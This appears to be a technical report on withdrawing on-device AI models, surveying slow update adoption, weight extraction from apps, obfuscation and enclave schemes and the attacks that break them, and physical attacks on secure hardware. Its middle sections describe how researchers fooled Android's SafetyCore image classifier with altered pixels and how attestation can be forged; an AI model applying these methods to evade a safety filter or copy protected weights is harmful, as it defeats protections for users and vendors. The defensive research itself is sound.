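Outside measurements of adoption can be badly wrong. In January 2026, the analytics company StatCounter estimated that only 15% or 16% of iPhones ran iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Shows Unusually Slow Adoption Months After Release* (2026) called this adoption unusually slow, then withdrew the conclusion because Apple had changed how its Safari browser identifies itself. A model vendor that counts the versions its devices report could make the same mistake, and an owner who controls the software can make a device report any version.

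Updates spread most slowly among users of Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machine. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked Ollama servers that anyone could reach over the internet and compared their version numbers with the releases that fixed five security flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses with a vulnerable version had upgraded by 13 February 2026. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, perhaps because the owner had shut the server down, hidden it or moved it to a new address. These owners had left their servers open to strangers, so they are probably less careful than most.

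The Ollama results also contradict the formula's assumption that the number of old copies can only fall. For each flaw, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after tracking began, already running a version older than the fix. The same could happen to a vendor's model if people restore old backups or switch on devices that have spent a year in a warehouse. The vendor therefore has to keep refusing a withdrawn version long after the curve has flattened.

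Automatic updating probably explains much of the difference between Microsoft's computers and the Ollama servers. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026), a study of a Bitcoin payment network, cites research by Frei and colleagues, who found that automatic updates are the main influence on how fast a population of programs gets patched. It also cites an estimate that about 40% of the computers running Parity, an Ethereum program, were still vulnerable a month after a security warning. If q is 5%, that implies an average wait of 30 days, ten times as long as in the example above.

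### Users who delete or block the model

Automatic updating helps a vendor replace a model quickly, but many people object when software puts large files on their computers without asking. Hanff's complaint about Chrome in spring 2026 made this conflict public. He had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated test of websites, and nobody ever typed or clicked in it. According to the Mac's log of file changes, Chrome created a folder for Gemini Nano the next day and had the 4-gigabyte weights file in place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later.

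Hanff argues that this breaks the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The dispute is largely about whether that exception applies. Hanff says Chrome works perfectly well without the file. Google said, in a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), that the model powers scam detection and other features without sending users' data to the cloud. That is a good reason to offer the model, but it doesn't show that users had asked for it.

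Google also pointed to its removal setting, which was slow to arrive. TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model* describes it in Canary, Chrome's experimental version, and on 6 May the Android Authority reporter still couldn't find it in Chrome on a Mac. Hanff found that one switch on Google's side controlled both the background download and whether the setting appeared. If so, users could not refuse the model in Chrome's settings before the download could begin.

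Turning the model off in the settings is the best outcome for revocation, because the official copy is removed and, unlike a file deleted by hand, does not come back. A user who keeps the model but blocks its updates, for example with a firewall, is a harder case because the old version keeps running. That user's device belongs in q even if it is online all day.

Windows gives users less choice. In June 2026, Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* described an uninstall button for Phi Silica on a hidden page in a test version of Windows. By August, according to Notebookcheck, the image generator was the only AI component users could remove, and Phi Silica was still part of Windows.

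Hanff wants Chrome to ask before it first downloads the model, and not to restore the file if the user deletes it. Neither change has to slow down a withdrawal, as long as the user's first consent also covers later updates. Asking again before every update would be a mistake, because the old model would keep running for everyone who ignored the question.

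## Extracting weights through software

If an attacker only blocks updates, the old model stays in the vendor's runtime, which could stop running it when its lease expires. A lease has no effect on weights the attacker has extracted. An attacker who controls the device's software can copy the model file if the vendor left it readable, capture the weights from memory after the runtime decrypts them, or train a surrogate model on the original model's answers.

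| Route | Access needed | How exact the copy is | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | The file itself, or the app's installation package | Identical | Encrypting the file |
| Capturing weights in use | Enough control to inspect a running program | Usually identical | Obfuscation, unusual formats, enclaves |
| Training a surrogate | Permission to run the model and see its answers | Approximate | Query limits, misleading answers |

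### Reading an unprotected file

An attacker often doesn't need a phone to read the model file. Many apps include their models in the installation package, so anyone can download the package from an app store, unpack it on a computer and look for the model.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found on-device models in 1,468 of them. Of those, 602 apps (41%) did not encrypt their models at all. Protection was least common on Google Play, where only 26% of apps with models protected them, compared with 66% in the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

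In *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) later ran the same scanning tool on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, but only about 3,000 distinct ones, because many apps shared the same model. The tool could read 48.81% of all the models and 33.83% of the distinct ones, so the readable models were more widely shared than the rest. Some of them are probably free models that the app developers had downloaded, and extracting those harms nobody.

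The 2020 figure is a percentage of apps and the 2024 figures are percentages of models, so comparing them doesn't show whether protection improved. But Nayan and colleagues found that the readable share kept rising over the years within their own sample.

An attacker can copy a model's weights exactly and still not have a working model. Apple's text-message filter for US English takes numbers as its input, and Agyemang and colleagues never found the component that turns text into those numbers, so they had to test the filter with their own substitute. They also tried to convert 855 of Apple's compiled models into a form that ordinary desktop tools can run, and succeeded with 155. Once a model runs, the attacker still has to work out what its outputs mean.

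Agyemang and colleagues also tested whether altered weights would run. On a jailbroken test device, they changed 16 bytes of one model's weights and reversed its answer on seven of eight test inputs. They found nothing on the device that checked the weights before using them. Their three reports to Apple covered other findings, not the readable weights, and Apple declined all three because none crossed a security boundary.

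### Why 8-bit compression is no protection

Vendors often shrink a model for phones by quantisation, which stores each weight as a small whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. The result may look scrambled, but the file also contains what anyone needs to reverse it. In the most common method, the runtime recovers each weight w from its stored number q with the formula

w ≈ s(q − z)

where s is a scale factor and z is the whole number that stands for zero. Suppose that s is 0.02 and z is 10. A weight of 1.003 becomes 60, because 1.003 / 0.02 + 10 is 60.15, which rounds to 60. Converting it back gives 0.02 × (60 − 10), or 1.00.

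The rounding error from quantisation does not help the vendor, since the official runtime uses the same rounded weights. The runtime also needs the scale (s) and zero point (z), so the vendor has to ship them with the model. Unlike encryption, quantisation does not depend on a secret key. Someone who only wants to run the copied model can leave the weights in 8-bit form.

Agyemang and colleagues recovered the layers and the quantisation scheme of an 8-bit model that detects Siri's wake word. Attackers convert quantised weights back into decimals mainly to calculate how small changes to an input affect the output. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe REOM, a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into a form that allows this calculation.

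### The SafetyCore case

Guyomard and colleagues used REOM on SafetyCore, the Android service whose detector they defeated. Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024 to check images for nudity and other sensitive content on behalf of apps. At the time of the study, only Google Messages used it. When the model classifies a picture as explicit, Messages blurs it and shows a warning.

The researchers found the model in an unencrypted file among those the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6 phone. A standard marker identified the file's format. REOM converted the 8-bit weights into decimals, and the researchers saw no significant difference between the converted model and the original.

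They then gave the model explicit and harmless pictures to work out what its four output scores meant. Some of the scores rose above 0.5 only for the explicit ones.

With the weights, the researchers could calculate which way to change each pixel to move the scores, then make many tiny changes that together reversed the classification. An attacker without the weights would have to find such changes by trial and error or with a surrogate model. The researchers altered three harmless pictures this way and sent them to an Android phone. The Messages app blurred all three and warned of possible explicit content.

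Guyomard and colleagues say that the same method lets an explicit picture through unblurred. For ethical reasons, they did not show an example. They conclude that an attacker can bypass the filter for any picture, because all Android devices share the same model.

That conclusion goes further than the published evidence. The three false alarms show that the extracted copy matches the detector on the phone closely enough to attack it, and a bypass would very probably work on some explicit pictures too. But the paper gives no success rate for false alarms or bypasses. The researchers saved their pictures without lossy compression because JPEG compression would have removed part of the alteration. An app that compressed pictures before checking them might stop some of these attacks.

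The researchers tried to use the weights to reconstruct the kind of images that Google had trained the model on, but failed. They think the training images were probably too varied.

All three authors work for Skyld AI, a French company that sells protection for AI models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models need protecting. This is a reason to be cautious about their broader claims, but less so about the finding that the file was unencrypted, which another researcher could check on the same version.

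### A public copy of Gemini Nano

Someone copied Gemini Nano's weights from a readable file in a 2024 test version of Chrome and posted them on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The page, headed *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, was still listed on 12 July 2026.

Chrome had left the weights readable, so the uploader did not have to break any encryption. The page gives the file's format and points to a free Google library that can run the model in a web page. Under "License", the uploader disclaims ownership and links to Google's rules for using generative AI.

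Hugging Face does not track downloads of this model, so the page doesn't show how many people have it. Later updates replaced the old weights inside Chrome but did not change the public copy.

### Capturing weights in use

Encryption would have stopped people from reading these files directly, and it takes little time. Nayan and colleagues tested a common method on a Pixel 6, and decrypting a 1-megabyte model took 0.02 seconds.

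The runtime has to multiply the weights by other numbers, which it can't do while they are under ordinary encryption. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Nayan and colleagues consider them far too slow for real apps. The runtime therefore has to decrypt the stored weights before using them, and a device owner who can inspect running programs can copy them then.

Extra layers of encryption don't change this. Sun and colleagues examined a loan app whose models were encrypted one by one, packed into an archive and encrypted again. They still captured the models, because the app had to remove every layer itself. In 12 of the 15 apps they list, the decrypted model was still in memory after the app had finished with it.

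A vendor can also avoid storing the model on the device by sending it afresh for each use. This helps with revocation because the vendor can refuse to send a withdrawn model. But Guyomard and colleagues point out that an attacker can capture the model as it loads. One authorised use before withdrawal is enough for the attacker to make a permanent copy.

#### How often capture works

Success rates vary widely between studies. Sun and colleagues tried to capture encrypted models from 82 apps. They got the AI feature to run in 29 and captured the model from 18 of those (62%, although the paper prints 66%). Because developers often buy the same models from the same suppliers, the 18 captures affected 347 apps. One encrypted model, which checks that the camera is seeing a live person, appeared in 81 apps. Withdrawing it would probably have required an update to all 81.

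Nayan and colleagues tried the same capture tool on ten randomly chosen encrypted models and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted inspection, and others would not run the AI feature without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. The tool also could not reliably identify where a model began and ended in memory.

According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a newer tool, DeMistify, reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). It finds the parts of an app that run the model and lets the attacker use them, bypassing restrictions such as licence checks. This rate is much higher than the others but not directly comparable, because the sample was not limited to encrypted models and reusing a model inside its app is not the same as extracting its weights.

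The failure on all ten models is good evidence that capturing encrypted models in bulk is hard, but it should not reassure a vendor with one valuable model to protect. Researchers who need a bank account to open an app will move on to the next app, while an attacker who wants that particular model can open the account and spend weeks on the remaining obstacles.

#### Making capture harder

Obfuscation, which disguises a model's structure or weights, can make the weights harder to extract. Huang and colleagues report on DynaMO, a system that alters the weights so that the model calculates correctly only when certain operations run together. DynaMO reduced the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, and used 28.1% more memory. Obfuscation can't hide everything, because the app still has to produce the right answers, and an attacker can study how it does so.

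Some developers go further and turn the whole model into program code, so there is no separate model file to find. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack, REDLC, that rebuilt 18 common models from such code with 99% accuracy.

Another approach ties the model to one app. MMGuard, which Huang and colleagues also cover, alters a model so that it gives poor answers without a key derived from the app's signature. MMGuard worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the model's startup time. However, its checks run in software that the attacker can change, and so would any revocation check in the app.

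Some commercial licences were hard to enforce in 2020. Sun and colleagues found that one supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices, and could not see how many devices used it. Across the apps they studied, they found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one that 12 companies shared. Apps that never checked their licence online would have kept working after the supplier cancelled it.

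Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models they had obtained, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not known how much damage a leak could do. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for hardware support. Secure enclaves are the main hardware remedy.

### Training a surrogate

Someone who can't get at the weights can still give the model many inputs, record the outputs, and train a new model to respond in the same way. An ordinary user has enough access to do this, although they will need to automate the process if they want thousands of answers.

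The surrogate's weights differ from the original's, and it may give different answers to inputs unlike those in its training. Nayan and colleagues repeated a laboratory test of this method and reached accuracies of 92% to 94%. They then looked for models from real apps to test it on, but only eight were in the right format, and none of those loaded. Most of the research they review uses small, standard image datasets, so the laboratory figures are weak evidence of how well anyone could copy a language model such as Gemini Nano.

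An approximate copy of a detector can be good enough for planning an attack on the original. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained surrogates for the models in ten real apps, then designed inputs to fool the surrogates. On average, 66.6% of the attacks also worked on the original models. A rough copy is much less useful to someone who wants to keep using a good translation model after the vendor has withdrawn it.

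Vendors can make an attacker's copy of a model less accurate by giving misleading answers. Adaptive misinformation, one defence tested by Nayan and colleagues, gives wrong answers when an input looks unlike those the model was built for. In the research they review, it reduced the copy's accuracy to 14.3%. But an honest user with an unusual photo may also get a wrong answer, and an attacker who uses realistic inputs may avoid the defence.

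Nayan and colleagues also suggest that a vendor could detect the attack, since 10,000 queries would noticeably increase a phone's power use. This is more convincing when the attacker doesn't own the phone. Owners who attack their own phones can leave them plugged in, and they control the software that enforces any query limit. The vendor also can't take back answers an attacker has already recorded.

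Research on defences has concentrated on theft. In their May 2026 review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected 61 papers (71 according to the introduction), 17 on attacks and 44 on defences. Of the 44 defence papers, 27 addressed the theft of models or other intellectual property. None explicitly addressed altered inputs like the pictures that fooled SafetyCore, although 6 of the 17 attack papers covered such attacks.

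## Secure enclaves, obfuscated weights and hardware locks

A secure enclave could stop a device owner from copying weights out of memory. It would also make revocation much stronger. If a model could answer only with the enclave's help, the vendor could withdraw the model by blocking that help. All the designs below that use an enclave assume that nobody can break into it, although laboratory attacks sometimes succeed.

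The main obstacle is that the enclaves in phones and PCs have too little memory and computing power for a whole language model. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, put the slowdown from running one there at roughly 50 times, so a reply that normally takes two seconds would take 100. Some newer graphics processors, such as NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell, can protect the data they process. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that many ordinary devices have nothing similar.

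Early designs ran a few sensitive layers in the enclave and the rest on the ordinary processor. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can copy the exposed layers and rebuild the missing ones with a little training. Later designs leave the large weight matrices outside the enclave but disguise them first.

### Computing with disguised weights

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weight matrices, which is too slow in an enclave. The enclave therefore disguises a weight matrix W as O(W), and the ordinary processor, usually a graphics or AI chip, multiplies the input X by O(W). The enclave then removes the effect of the disguise from the result to get XW, the product of the input and the original weights. The enclave also does the lighter calculations between multiplications.

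Suppose that W has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and that the input is X = (1, 2). The correct answer is

XW = (1×2 + 2×4, 1×1 + 2×3) = (10, 7)

To disguise W, the enclave multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 5, then swaps the columns. O(W) has the rows (5, 6) and (15, 12), and the processor computes

X·O(W) = (1×5 + 2×15, 1×6 + 2×12) = (35, 30)

The enclave swaps the two numbers to get (30, 35), then divides the first by 3 and the second by 5 to get the correct result, (10, 7). An owner who copies O(W) has the wrong weights. If the vendor withdraws the model and the enclave deletes its record of the swap and the two factors, the official runtime can't use O(W) either.

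Zhou and colleagues compare designs that use one or more of four disguises. The table shows how much computation it takes to undo each disguise for a single row of input to a layer with 768 rows and 768 columns, the size used in BERT-Base, a small language model. Computing XW itself takes 589,824 multiplications.

| Disguise | What the enclave does to W | Multiplications or divisions to undo it |
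|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorders the columns | None |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by its own secret number | 768 |
| Low-rank mask | Adds the product of two thin matrices, here two columns wide | 3,072 |
| Sparse mask | Adds secret numbers to a few entries, here 1% | About 5,900 |
| Fully random mask | Adds a secret random number to every entry | 589,824 |

None of these designs uses a fully random mask, which would hide every weight but save the enclave no work. If O(W) = W + R, the enclave has to subtract XR from the result, and computing XR takes as long as computing XW, the multiplication it was handing to the other processor.

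### Noise prepared in advance

Another approach is to add random noise to the inputs and compute its effect beforehand. TransLinkGuard, designed by Li and colleagues, does this and also permutes the weights. For every request, the enclave must reorder the intermediate results to match the permuted weights. No request can succeed without the enclave, which makes the design well suited to revocation. To keep the order secret, the enclave adds noise m to the intermediate results before reordering them. It must later subtract mW, which is computed beforehand because computing it is as slow as the multiplication the enclave is trying to avoid.

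Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that such a system can reach a practical speed only with a shortcut. The enclave stores a few noise vectors and their effects, then mixes them in new random proportions for each request. The mixtures vary only in the directions of the stored vectors, although they look random. If the enclave stored ten vectors for a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,086 independent combinations of those inputs would carry no noise.

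An attacker who records enough requests can therefore work out where the noise lies, then recover the secret order and the weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, an open language model, in about 6 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They also showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights. The attacker doesn't need to break the enclave, but does need full control of everything outside it, which a device owner may well have.

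The same shortcut weakens the checks that some designs make on the ordinary processor. A system called Soter mixes the real inputs with test inputs for which the enclave already has the answers. Every test input is a combination of ten stored ones, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and alter the other results. An owner could use this to change what a safety filter reports without the enclave detecting it.

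### The Collapse attack

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on all four of the low-compute disguises. It works because permutation and scaling change the order and length of the columns but not their directions. In the 2 × 2 example, the original columns were (2, 4) and (1, 3), and the disguised ones are (5, 15) and (6, 12). The lower number in the first disguised column is three times the upper one, as in (1, 3), and in the second it is twice the upper one, as in (2, 4).

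The attacker still has to find out which column is which. Collapse assumes that the vendor built its model by fine-tuning a public one, which usually changes the weights only slightly. If the public model has the columns (2.1, 4) and (1, 2.9), the attacker can match each disguised column to the public column that points in nearly the same direction.

The two masks do change the directions, though not enough. A sparse mask leaves almost every number in a column as it was. A low-rank mask two columns wide can push a column of 768 numbers in only two directions, so the other 766 are free of it. Piling up more disguises of the same kinds doesn't help either, because two permutations in a row are just another permutation. Zhou and colleagues prove that every efficient combination of the four comes down to

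O(W) = (W + S + L)DΠ

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation.

Once the attacker has removed most of the disguise, a short round of training corrects the remaining errors. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker query the model to collect labelled examples amounting to at most 1% of the original training data.

They tested the weight disguises from three designs published in 2025, among others. LoRO uses a low-rank mask, TSQP uses scaling, and ArrowCloak combines a low-rank mask with scaling and permutation. They attacked the image classifier ViT-Base and three language models with up to 1.54 billion weights. The table shows the accuracy of the attacker's surrogates in per cent. For the language models, this is the average over three tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In the "black-box" column, the attacker ignored the disguised weights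 and trained the public model on the same examples. In the last column, the attacker had the real weights.

| Model | Black-box | LoRO | TSQP | ArrowCloak | Real weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 68.4 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| BERT-Base | 55.8 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.9 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.8 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 93.9 |

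Across all ten pairs of model and task, the surrogates averaged between 90.3% and 90.6% against these three designs, compared with a black-box average of 62.5% and an average of 91.1% with the real weights. The disguises lowered the attacker's average by less than one percentage point. TransLinkGuard's permutation did no better, at 90.6%, although in 2024 Li and colleagues had found that attackers gained almost nothing from its locked weights. Combining all four disguises lowered the average only to 90.0%.

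The earlier designs had looked safe partly because the disguised weights are useless until the disguise is undone. An attacker who trained directly on the disguised weights reached only about 40%, well below the black-box figure. Zhou and colleagues say that designers typically showed that a few obvious attacks failed and then declared their scheme secure.

Zhou and colleagues used only small models and classification tasks, and they ran each main comparison with a single random seed. They tested the disguises on their own, not as part of complete products. But the gap between 62.5% and 90% is far too large to come from the choice of seed.

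The need for a public base model is a more important restriction. A model that its vendor trained from scratch and never published would be harder to attack this way. A leaked older version, like the 2024 copy of Gemini Nano, might work in place of a public base if the new weights were close enough to the old ones. The attack by Saini and colleagues doesn't need a public model.

### Why changing the disguise can backfire

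Every few requests, the enclave in several of these designs changes how it obfuscates the weights, much as security engineers usually change keys often so that a stolen key is soon useless. Zhou and colleagues found that these changes can make the weights easier to extract, because each one shows the attacker the same weights in another form.

If the enclave releases W + L₁ and later W + L₂, subtracting one from the other cancels W and leaves L₁ − L₂, which gives the attacker information about the masks. Scaling and permutation complicate the comparison, but Collapse can first align the columns of different views. It needs four views to separate the low-rank masks from the weights. In three runs against all four disguises on BERT-Base, it matched every column correctly and reconstructed the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity.

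A vendor that obfuscated the same weights differently for each monthly update would probably have the same problem. An owner who kept the old files could compare them with the new ones, even if the enclave had deleted the old keys.

As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns. In the 2 × 2 example, the enclave could replace the first column with the sum of both, (3, 7), and the second with the first plus twice the second, (4, 10). Neither new column points in the same direction as an original one. The full scheme also mixes the rows.

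Against this scheme, the average accuracy of Collapse's surrogates fell to 62.2%, about the same as for surrogates built without the disguised weights. But on the film-review task, the surrogate of Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 66.9%, compared with 51.2% in the black-box case.

Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse without adapting it to the new scheme. They say so and claim no general security. Collapse relies on column directions, so it unsurprisingly fails once those are gone. Earlier schemes also held up until somebody designed an attack for them, so nobody should rely on this one until researchers have tried to undo the mixing itself.

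Speed is also still a problem. In a prototype, one block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds with the stronger scheme. The graphics processor's work took only about 5 milliseconds of that, and the rest went to disguising the data, moving it and recovering the results. The whole model has 12 blocks, so one input would take about 11 seconds. ArrowCloak was no faster, at 923 milliseconds per block. The enclave side of the prototype ran in Python, and a commercial version could surely be faster, but it would have to be very much faster to be pleasant to use on a phone.

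### Withholding a small part of the weights

Instead of disguising all the weights, a vendor can keep back a few that the model can't work without. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, a design from Microsoft, split the model between the user's device and a secure place, which can be the vendor's cloud or an enclave. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

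W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each pattern is a column of numbers u times a row vᵀ, and its factor σ gives its size. The secure side keeps the few largest patterns of selected matrices, and the device gets everything else. If the secure side keeps ten patterns of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it does 81,920 multiplications per input, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix.

Losing even a few patterns can ruin a model. Refael and colleagues removed fewer than ten patterns from one type of layer at a time, in a single block of each of three language models. For some types of layer, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from around 10 to several thousand.

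The secure side must hide a layer's true inputs and outputs from the device, because an attacker with enough of them could solve for the missing weights. It therefore adds random noise to each input, has the device multiply the sum by the weights it holds, and subtracts the noise's precomputed effect from the result. A cloud server can prepare new noise for every request, but a phone's enclave would have difficulty doing so. If the enclave reused a small stock of noise, it would probably have the weakness that Saini and colleagues exploited.

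Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) prove in *SLIP-SEC* that this exchange reveals nothing to the device beyond the model's inputs and answers and the weights already on the device. They also add a version that detects when a device returns false results. The proof protects the model only under the assumption that the split is "safe", meaning that the exposed weights give an attacker no real advantage over just asking the model questions.

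The evidence comes from a retraining experiment on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. When the device did 92% to 97.5% of the work, ten rounds of training on a public dataset did not restore the exposed part. Splits that exposed more of the model were easier to repair. This is encouraging, but the experiment tried only one standard form of fine-tuning, and a serious attacker could use more data and a better method.

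SLIP assumes the right kind of attacker for a model on someone else's device: an owner who has full administrator rights and unlimited physical access, and who can query the secure side freely. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that such an owner can still train a surrogate model on the answers.

If SLIP's secure side is the vendor's server, the vendor can stop the model on every device as quickly as it could stop a cloud model. But the model then needs a connection for every answer, so this form of SLIP would be no use for a maintenance assistant on a ship at sea.

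*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a design mainly from Samsung, keeps everything on the device. It also removes the largest patterns from the base model, usually four per matrix, but puts them into the adapters that authorised users receive. It then splits each adapter into an encrypted-looking file, which anyone may copy, and a small set of restoration keys in an enclave. A vendor could withdraw a single adapter by deleting its keys.

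Ahn and colleagues tested LoREnc mainly on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a score for how well each picture matches its description. The original model scored 0.267, and the protected model scored 0.118 without the keys. With the keys, its results matched the original model's. The table shows how the protected model's score recovered when they retrained it without the keys.

| Training examples | Score after retraining |
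|---|---|
| None | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 |

Ahn and colleagues describe the last score as far below the original, but a single pass through the examples recovered about three quarters of what the model had lost. Withholding 64 patterns instead of four held the score down to 0.187. It also slowed the part of the model that they timed on a phone by 28%, compared with 0.2% for four patterns.

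LoREnc is designed to resist an attacker who has the model files but not the keys. Ahn and colleagues exclude leaked keys and physical attacks from the threat model. However, an owner with an authorised adapter already has the keys on the device, and the runtime uses them every time the model runs. If the runtime uses them outside a secure enclave, the owner can copy them and keep a working model for that adapter's task after the vendor withdraws it. Using the keys only inside the enclave would be safer, but the paper's timings come from a standard benchmark app and don't appear to include the time an enclave would add.

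### Tying a model to particular hardware

A vendor could also try to make the weights useless on any hardware but its own. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan et al., 2024) describes two ways to do this without an enclave. A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on other chips, and a hard lock encrypts the weights with a key derived from the authorized chip.

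Soft locks take advantage of the fact that chips support different number formats and compression methods. The vendor fine-tunes the model to give good answers in the configuration that the authorised chip supports and bad ones in another. The training minimises

loss(authorised) + λ(ε − loss(unauthorised))²

where loss measures the model's errors, ε is the high level of error that the vendor wants on other hardware, and λ sets how much that goal counts. One image classifier with 100 categories was 78% accurate in the authorised configuration and about 1% accurate, no better than guessing, in the other.

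The lock doesn't work for every pair of formats. When Clifford and colleagues tried to separate two 8-bit formats, accuracy in the authorised one fell to about half, and accuracy in the other was almost as high. An attacker can also imitate the authorised format in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights, which would inconvenience a company with millions of customers but hardly matter to one person at home. Retraining removed some of the locks within about five passes through the data, and adding random noise to the weights weakened others.

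In a hard lock, the runtime measures some property of the chip, known as a fingerprint, turns the measurement into a key and decrypts the weights as it loads them. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles that a graphics processor takes to do a long series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. In a 2025 poster, Clifford and colleagues report that trying each value takes up to 2.7 seconds for a small image model, depending on how the vendor transforms the weights. At that rate, one machine could try them all in about a month, and a hundred machines in a few hours. An attacker may not have to guess, because graphics cards built on the same chip can share a fingerprint, which anyone who owns one of the cards can measure.

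A much stronger fingerprint uses the pattern of ones and zeros in a chip's memory when it powers on. Tiny manufacturing differences make this pattern distinctive, and it can supply more than 256 bits, far too many to guess. This method needs support that the chip's firmware currently lacks.

However good the fingerprint is, these locks are designed to stop an attacker who has the weights but not the authorised hardware. Clifford and colleagues say explicitly that the locks don't protect against someone with physical access to that hardware. The owner of a phone or PC always has that access, and can capture a hard-locked model from memory after the device decrypts it. A soft lock is part of the weights, so it would survive in a copy, but it would only make that copy less convenient to use.

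Hard locks also do little for revocation, even on devices that nobody has tampered with. Clifford and colleagues count it as an advantage that the chip supplies its own key, so vendors don't have to manage any. But this also leaves the vendor with no key to withdraw. The chip will keep producing the same fingerprint and unlocking the old model unless the runtime also requires a lease.

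## Physical attacks on secure hardware and forged attestation

Revocation through a secure enclave works only if the enclave holds up against a person who owns the machine and can open it.

Suppose a customer runs a vendor's model in an enclave on a server in its own building. The vendor checks the hardware's attestation, sends the key that decrypts the weights, and gives the enclave permission to run the model until 30 June. On 1 June, the vendor withdraws the model.

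Revoking a model's weights has no effect on someone who has already extracted them or the key to the encrypted file.

Withdrawing a model also depends on genuine attestation. If the customer can forge it, an altered runtime that ignores the withdrawal passes as the approved one and may also receive the next version of the model.

Finally, the enclave needs freshness, which means the hardware can distinguish the newest stored value from older ones. When the withdrawal arrives, the enclave replaces "permitted until 30 June" with "withdrawn". An attacker who makes the enclave read the old value again restores the permission without decrypting anything. If the enclave keeps its record of the date in the same memory, the attacker may also be able to revive an expired permission.

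In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of Intel SGX, which are protections built into server chips. TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to protect a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from whoever operates the server, and SGX is meant to protect a single program. Phones and ordinary laptops don't use these systems.

### TEE.fail and stolen keys

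In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company observed the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Their equipment used second-hand parts and cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

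The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who sees an encrypted value repeat at an address knows that the data has repeated. This was enough for the researchers to work out secret keys while the processor was using them.

Researchers extracted a key at the root of the attestation process from a fully updated Intel server with Intel's highest trust status. With that key, they could use an unprotected computer to sign any SGX or TDX report they liked. On an AMD server, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, even with AMD's newest defence against this kind of observation switched on.

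The researchers did not try to extract a model's weights, but others have done so by different means. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) cites two earlier attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used AMD's encrypted memory to leak neural networks' weights and users' inputs. An attacker who has the encrypted model file needs only the decryption key and doesn't have to recover gigabytes of weights from memory traffic.

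Secret, a blockchain network targeted in TEE.fail, gives all its validating computers the same master key and stores it in their enclaves. By attacking one computer's enclave, Chuang and colleagues obtained the key for the whole network. A vendor that encrypts its weights with the same key for every customer takes the same risk. Separate keys would let the vendor deny future versions to a customer caught extracting its key, but they wouldn't protect the current weights, which are the same on every machine.

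### DDRop and missing freshness

DDRop, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published in September 2026, changes what the processor reads from memory, whereas TEE.fail only observes memory. It drops selected writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The parts for the attack device cost $159 each when built ten at a time, not counting development or assembly (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the device.

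The researchers compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If an attacker blocks a write, the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. The processor can confirm that the memory is encrypted, but not that its contents are current.

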